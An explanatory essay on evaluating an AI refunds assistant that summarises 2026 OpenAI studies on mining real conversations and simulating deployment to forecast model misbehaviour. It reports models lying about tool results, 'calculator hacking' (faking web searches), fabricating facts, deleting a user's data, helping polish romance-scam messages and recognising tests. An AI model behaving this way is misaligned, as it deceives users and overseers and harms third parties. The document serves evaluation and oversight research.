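A check can catch a failure nobody anticipated, because it doesn't have to name the failure. Crash detectors, for example, flag a crash whatever caused it. By 2018, Böhme's own fuzzers had found more than 100 bugs, including over 40 security vulnerabilities.

One such check is an invariant, a condition that must always hold. In a small example from Dijkstra, the condition is that a number r is at least zero and less than another number d. The code halves d and, if d is then no larger than r, subtracts d from r. If r is 5 and d is 8, they become 1 and 4, so the condition still holds. Dijkstra considers the cases with and without the subtraction and proves that the condition holds afterwards for every starting value, which testing could never show.

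The shop could require that every refund belongs to an order, and that the refunds on an order never add up to more than the customer paid. The second rule would catch a customer who collects the same full refund in two conversations, or a new model that sometimes pays twice, without anyone having to foresee either case. If the payment code enforces the rule, the assistant can't break it, whatever it writes. The code must check the total and make the payment in a single database operation. Otherwise, two simultaneous conversations could both pass the check before either refund was paid.

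This protection depends on the rule being right and the records being accurate. A manager who adds $5 in compensation to a full refund would break the rule for a good reason. The protection also covers only what the database stores. The advice to lie would pass, since the resulting refund belongs to a real order and goes to the right card. An assistant that refused every refund would also pass, because these rules limit only what it pays.

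Equivalence checks can cover some of what the assistant writes. The team sends two requests that should have the same outcome and compares the answers, without needing to know which answer is right. For example, it could send the kettle message once in careful English and once full of spelling errors, or in English and Spanish. If the assistant pays one customer and refuses the other, at least one answer is wrong. Software can generate such pairs from thousands of real requests, so the check may reveal a weakness with Spanish speakers that nobody had suspected.

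Somebody still has to decide which requests are equivalent. Changing "unopened" to "unused" can change the correct answer, because an unused kettle may be out of its box and no longer qualify for a refund. The comparison must also distinguish important differences in wording from harmless ones, which may require an LLM judge with weaknesses of its own.

Some pairs of requests that differ only in wording will get different results by chance. At an 80% pass rate, even two runs of the same request disagree 32% of the time. The team needs to compare the pairs' disagreement rate with this baseline. If the pairs disagree 45% of the time, only the extra 13 points are evidence that the wording matters.

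An equivalence check also misses mistakes that the assistant makes consistently. If the assistant tells both customers to describe the kettle as faulty, the two answers match and the pair passes. To find that failure, someone would have to read the conversations without a fixed list of things to look for.

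## Searching real conversations for unanticipated failures: two OpenAI methods

The refunds shop could pay someone to read conversations without a list of faults to look for, but at 100,000 conversations a day, that person could read very few of them. In 2026 OpenAI published two methods that use language models for most of this reading. One reviews past conversations in which the user became unhappy. The other has an unreleased model continue old conversations, which might reveal new kinds of failure before customers encounter them.

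### Conversations in which the user's mood got worse

The method in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) relies on people reacting when a model lets them down, even if they don't notice what went wrong. LLM judges at OpenAI search past ChatGPT conversations for a drop in the user's mood, without being told which failures to expect. They check whether ChatGPT did anything that might have caused the drop, and quote the passage as evidence. Models then group the diagnoses into themes. The search covers only users whose settings let OpenAI use their conversations.

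In one conversation, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete selected data. The request didn't specify whether to clear cells or remove whole rows. ChatGPT didn't ask which the user wanted, and wrote code that removed whole rows without making a backup. The user then reported losing all their data. A grader that read only ChatGPT's reply could easily have passed it, because the fault became obvious only in the user's next message.

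In another, ChatGPT ended almost every message with the same question about whether to go on, when it could have just taken the next step. It did this for eight turns in a row, until the user told it to stop. Each message might have passed if tested alone.

It is hard to say whether these failures were unanticipated, partly because OpenAI hasn't published what its staff had discussed beforehand. Its Model Spec already includes general rules to ask clarifying questions when appropriate and to avoid redundant text, but nobody could have written the Excel task from those rules. If a failure counts as anticipated only when a colleague could build a test from its description, the macro may count as new.

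Sheahan found that conversations with a worsening mood were roughly twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec, but she doesn't give the underlying rates. If 1% of other conversations contained a violation, about 2% of the flagged ones would. A reviewer reading only flagged conversations would find violations twice as fast, but about 98 of every 100 conversations would still contain none. Mood also worsens when the assistant has done nothing wrong. At the shop, many of the unhappiest customers will be people whose late refund requests the assistant correctly refused.

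The judges therefore have to separate real faults from mere disappointment. To compare how well models do this, Sheahan built a test set from real conversations and from ones in which people had tried to provoke bad behaviour. Judges rated the severity of each fault from 0 to 7, and she compared their ratings with human experts' labels. GPT-5 was best both at judging severity and at finding real faults without false alarms, followed by o3 and then o1. She concludes that o1, then about a year old, was not capable enough for this work.

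The ranking is probably sound, but the test set contained a higher share of bad behaviour than real traffic does, which makes any judge look more precise than it would be in use. Suppose a judge catches 80% of faulty conversations and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. If half the test set is faulty, 94% of its flags are correct. If only 2% of real conversations are faulty, about 25% of its flags on real traffic are correct.

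Sheahan also checked whether the judges could detect known differences between models from the conversations alone. The judges found that GPT-5 had a less colloquial tone than GPT-4o and made fewer untrue statements, which matched users' complaints and OpenAI's release notes. This shows that the judges respond to real differences, though people had already noticed these.

The method is weakest when a failure leaves the user satisfied. Many people liked the flattery of April 2025, and a customer who follows the assistant's advice to describe a kettle as faulty gets the money and says thank you. Sheahan gives an example that the method nearly missed. A user asked ChatGPT to polish increasingly intense messages begging another person for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams, and ChatGPT did it. The method found the conversation only because the messages described distress, which the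 model classified as a sign that the user might be upset. Sheahan calls this "a fortunate catch". The person who might have lost money took no part in the conversation, and a calmer request would probably have gone unnoticed.

The shop could reduce this weakness by also giving its judge a random sample. Reading 2,000 conversations, half with a drop in mood and half drawn at random, would cost $100 at the assumed 5 cents each. The shop would still learn about a failure only after it had reached customers.

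### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, try to find failures earlier. Their method, deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. The team draws user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to and including that message, and removes everything after it.
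2. The unreleased model writes the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. An automated auditor reads the new replies and looks for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the team's list.
4. The team adds any important finds to the list and freezes the grading instructions for every category. It then counts how often each category occurs, and those rates are its forecast.
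5. If the team releases the model, it runs the same graders on real conversations with it and compares the results with the forecast.

Suppose a December customer at the shop has written "my aunt gave me this, i dont have an order number". The team deletes the current assistant's answer and has the new version write its own. The customer has supplied a test case about gift recipients that no engineer had to think of. The sample is also random, so statistical bounds such as the rule of three apply to it, though they didn't apply to the 300 hand-picked tasks.

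Freezing the graders keeps a change in grading from looking like a change in the product, but it also preserves the graders' mistakes. If a grader misses half of all invented policies, the forecast and the observed rate will both be half the true rate, and the forecast will look perfect. A good forecast therefore shows only that the team can predict its graders' results.

The method generates only one new reply per conversation. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement in their estimates when they generated several turns, but some faults show up only over several turns. If a new model had a habit of asking permission in every message, it would ask once in a replay, and the auditor might not flag it. The method would probably also have missed the Claude Code caching error of March 2026, because a replay starts from a stored conversation rather than a session that has been idle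 for an hour.

Replays of real conversations are also harder for a model to recognise as tests than ordinary evaluations are. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations. When Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of transcripts from each group of ordinary evaluations.

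Models recognized the ordinary evaluations largely by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. A refunds suite with realistic messages might be harder to recognize as a test. According to a reply under the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, models also start to mention tests when a tool returns an error or a file changes unexpectedly, in both real use and simulations.

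### How good the forecasts were

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, drawn from four releases of OpenAI's reasoning models: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The researchers forecast the behaviour of the last three. They used graders built on GPT-5 to check for 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern content the model shouldn't produce, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine concern honesty or how the model does its work, such as lying about what a tool returned.

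Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts with two cheaper ones. One used OpenAI's existing sets of difficult prompts, which came from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved and covered nine of the content categories. The other assumed that every rate would be the same as the previous model's.

The simulation did best at predicting whether a failure would become more or less common. In 13 cases, the rate of a content category changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these cases, compared with 7 for the difficult prompts. The cases come from all three releases, although the forum post presents the corresponding percentages as results of the GPT-5.4 study. For GPT-5.4 alone, the simulation was right in 4 of 4 cases and the difficult prompts in 2 of 4.

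Much of the gap comes from extremism, which accounts for three of the six cases that the difficult prompts got wrong. No model failed any of the extremism prompts, so the failure rate was zero for every release, and the researchers counted each tie as a wrong answer. Without those three cases, the result is 9 of 10 against 7 of 10 for the difficult prompts, a difference that could easily be chance. But the ties were also a real failure of the prompts, which didn't detect that extremist content rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.4.

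When rates changed by less than a factor of 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction in 8 of 14 cases, and the difficult prompts did so in 9 of 14. Neither result is clearly better than chance, though a team has less reason to worry about changes this small.

Forecasting the actual rates was harder. The study measures error as a ratio, so that predicting 10 when the true rate is 15 is an error of 1.5×, as is predicting 15 when it is 10. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median error was 1.5×, but the largest were roughly ten times that. Some of the GPT-5.4 forecasts show how uneven the results were:

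| Category | Rate with GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed with GPT-5.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

All rates are per 100,000 replies. The simulation predicted the tripling of lies about tools almost exactly. It also predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, but they rose by a fifth. Emotional reliance, for which OpenAI had introduced tests in October 2025, more than doubled, although the simulation had predicted a slight fall.

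Over all 20 categories, the simulation was no better than assuming that nothing would change. On the statistical score that Williams and colleagues had chosen in advance, the simulation's forecast was closer in 11 categories, but its average was slightly worse. The test gave no evidence that the simulation was better (p = 0.66).

OpenAI puts more weight on the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation's estimate was closer than the no-change forecast in 8 of these, but in only 3 of the 9 steadier categories. Large changes matter most to a team deciding on a release, but the team can't know beforehand which categories will change. Choosing them afterwards also biases the comparison against the no-change forecast, which must be wrong by at least 1.5× in every one. A no-change forecast can never warn of an increase, though. The simulation would have warned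 OpenAI about the lies about tools, so it seems useful as a warning even though its rates are unreliable.

The table shows the second of two sets of forecasts. The researchers registered the first set on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered the second set on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The first set did not significantly beat either alternative (p = 0.64 against unchanged rates and 0.13 against the difficult prompts).

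The researchers then found two errors in the figures for the alternatives. One listed GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change forecast look worse. The other made the difficult prompts look worse. Correcting both raised the p-value for the advantage over difficult prompts from 0.006 to 0.047, and the researchers no longer treat that result as a confirmed prediction. They published all of these versions.

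### Calculator hacking and the search for new failures

GPT-5.1 introduced a fault that the researchers call calculator hacking, in which the model used its browser tool to do sums while behaving as though it had searched the web. This was the only significant new kind of misbehaviour that OpenAI knew of in the ChatGPT conversations from these releases, so no other case was available to test whether the auditor can discover new kinds of misbehaviour.

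Williams and colleagues tested the auditor by replaying older conversations with GPT-5.1. The auditor picked out calculator hacking, and they conclude that it would have done so before the release. A suite of past failures could not have exposed this fault, but the older conversations didn't need to contain it, because GPT-5.1 produced it when continuing them.

But the researchers ran the test in retrospect, already knowing what there was to find. Calculator hacking was also an easy target, since OpenAI's charts show it as the most common misaligned behaviour in any of these releases. Williams and colleagues themselves call the result limited evidence, and we can't tell much from it about how often the auditor would find a rarer or subtler fault.

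The same behaviour then had the worst forecast for GPT-5.4. The simulation predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 replies, which would have led a team relying on it to think the problem was nearly solved. The observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Assuming no change would have given 11.0, which is too low by a factor of about three.

To find the cause, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 and compared the results with what users had received. Since the model and the conversations were the same, any difference had to come from the simulation. Such differences explained most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5×. The researchers suspect they had generated the replies through different software from the kind that serves ChatGPT, and say they have since fixed this. The paper includes no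 ChatGPT forecast made and checked after the fix.

The shop can run this test with little extra work by replaying last week's conversations with the current assistant before it replays any with a new version. If the current assistant invented a policy in 20 of 10,000 real replies but does so in only 2 of 10,000 replayed ones, something is wrong with the replay.

Williams and colleagues also searched about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 and found no new kind of misbehaviour. They had calculated beforehand how rare a new kind would have to be for the search to miss it. They assumed that there are at most ten new kinds, and that the auditor notices any that appears at least ten times in the sample. To keep the total risk of missing one at 5%, each may have only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. A kind expected to appear 20 times in the sample meets that condition. Under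 these assumptions, the search had about a 95% chance of catching every new kind that occurs at least 2.9 times per 100,000 conversations.

This limit is nearly seven times what the rule of three would give for 700,000 clean trials, because it allows for an auditor that needs several examples to detect a pattern. Nobody has measured whether ten examples are enough. If the auditor doesn't classify a behavior as a fault, more examples won't help, and a similar auditor searching the real conversations after release would miss it too.

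Suppose the shop replays 10,000 conversations and pays 7 cents to generate and audit each reply, or $700 in all. By the same reasoning, it could expect to notice only faults that affect at least 0.2% of replies. Planted faults can test the auditor as well as the graders, as long as the person who invents them hasn't read the auditor's instructions.

An auditor at the shop would probably also have to work without the model's raw reasoning, which companies that rent a model usually can't see. OpenAI's graders for dishonesty and similar faults read this reasoning, and they identify a fabricated fact partly from signs of doubt in it. Losing it may be tolerable for many faults. In a test on public conversations, hiding the reasoning from the graders raised the average error for these categories from 2.5× to 3.1×, a difference that was not statistically significant. Estimates of how often a model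 conceals its uncertainty lost the most accuracy.

Reading the reasoning may become less useful to OpenAI as well. In its September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model has lower "monitorability" than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

### How quickly old conversations go out of date

Replay works only if old conversations resemble new ones, so the study also contains some evidence on drift. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error was 2.44×, compared with 1.75× for recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat forecasts still correctly predicted which of two models would do better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

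The gap between 1.75× and 2.44× may not be due only to the conversations being two or three years old. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) describes several other differences. WildChat's users got free access to a chatbot in return for letting researchers publish what they wrote, so they may have avoided sensitive subjects. About 67% of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Almost none involved the tools that ChatGPT now has.

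The missing tools seem to matter most. Sheahan and Carroll connect six categories with agents, including lying about tools and misrepresenting finished work, and the errors in these were about 37 times as large as in the rest. Calculator hacking is one of the six, but GPT-5.1 showed it on WildChat conversations at close to its real rate, so even old and simple conversations can sometimes bring out a new fault.

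The researchers measured drift more cleanly by comparing conversations with the same product a few months apart. They had GPT-5.4 continue conversations from GPT-5.2's period, mostly December and January, and from its own period in March. The model and the software were the same in both runs, so any difference came from what users wrote and what had already happened in the conversation. This difference accounts for the remaining error of up to about 2.5× mentioned above. It was smaller for most categories, so conversations a few months old seem good enough for a rough forecast.

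In the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week within a release than it did from one release to the next, although the largest changes tended to come with a new model. Users' requests may have changed, but OpenAI also updated the system prompt and other settings during a release, and the analysis can't separate these causes. Williams and colleagues had sampled from long periods to cover more situations, but they now think the most recent conversations might have been better.

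This matters to any team that compares the week before a release with the week after. If the shop's rate of invented policies rises from 20 to 30 per 100,000 when it changes models, the new model may be worse, or the increase may be due to the start of the Christmas gift season. Having both models continue the same 10,000 conversations rules out the second explanation. This comparison may be the most useful part of the method for a small team, because it doesn't depend on forecasting the true rate.

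### Conversations that a team cannot replay

A new feature has no past conversations to replay. If the shop starts to offer exchanges, last month's customers won't have asked for one in the way customers do once they know they can. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show how well the method works when a model gains a major new ability. The team would have to write tests in advance, release the feature to a few customers and later replay those customers' conversations.

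A new policy causes a milder version of the problem. The shop can put the 14-day rule into the system prompt before it replays old conversations, but in some of them the assistant may already have promised the customer 30 days. The new version then has to deal with a contradiction that no future customer will face. The team could leave out conversations that mention the old rule, but it would then lose many of those about late returns.

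Tools are a harder problem, because an unreleased model might do real damage with them, such as sending someone money when a refund is replayed. To avoid this, OpenAI has another language model imitate the tools. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to its coding agent, Codex. They gave the imitator the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to some network services.

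To test how realistic this was, they showed a judge the real continuation and the imitation side by side and asked it to pick the real one. Without the extra material, the judge mistook the imitation for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all of it, the judge was wrong 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would produce. However, the judge and the imitator were both built on GPT-5.4, so a better judge might still tell them apart. The original conversation also helps least when the new model does something very different from the old one, and new failures may well begin in those cases.

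The researchers used these tasks to forecast how GPT-5.5 would behave as a coding agent inside OpenAI, and found it more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories. The study doesn't compare that forecast with GPT-5.5's later behavior.

The shop's assistant has only a few tools, so the shop can run them on a copy of its database and doesn't need an imitator. The copy has to show each order as it was when the customer wrote. If it already includes the refund the customer later received, the new assistant will correctly refuse a second refund, and the replay won't show how it would have handled the original request.

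For privacy reasons, OpenAI used only conversations from people who allow it to learn from their data, and it automatically removed names and account details. It also excluded temporary chats, business accounts and API traffic. It left out conversations with attached files for technical reasons. People who refuse permission may well discuss more sensitive matters, and the study cannot show whether models behave worse in their conversations.

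The shop rents its model through the API, and API traffic is excluded. Even a flawless simulation by its provider would therefore be based on what people ask ChatGPT, and would contain no conversations with a refunds assistant. The shop has to replay its own conversations, with its customers' permission where the law requires it. The assistant needs names and order numbers to look up orders, so the shop would have to replace them with invented ones instead of deleting them, and make the same replacements in the copied database.

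Privacy also keeps outsiders from repeating the main study. All the results in this section come from OpenAI staff, and most concern OpenAI models. WildChat, however, is open to everyone, and Sheahan and Carroll used it to compare 15 models from four companies. They had each model answer 10,000 prompts, then asked GPT-5.4 to flag anything misaligned, without giving it a list of categories.

For the 11 models that also appeared in published results from Petri, the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs. Petri is an Anthropic tool that generates long conversations designed to provoke serious misbehaviour, so its close agreement with a ranking based on ordinary chat is surprising. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both methods may mostly measure common faults, such as weak handling of uncertainty. In that case the agreement is little evidence that either method would find a rare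 or unfamiliar fault. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models, though switching to o3 as the judge hardly changed the order.

OpenAI says it has used findings from simulated deployments in release decisions, and it expects the method to play a larger role as it becomes easier to run. Given the forecast for calculator hacking, it would help if the company published each later forecast next to the rate it then observed.
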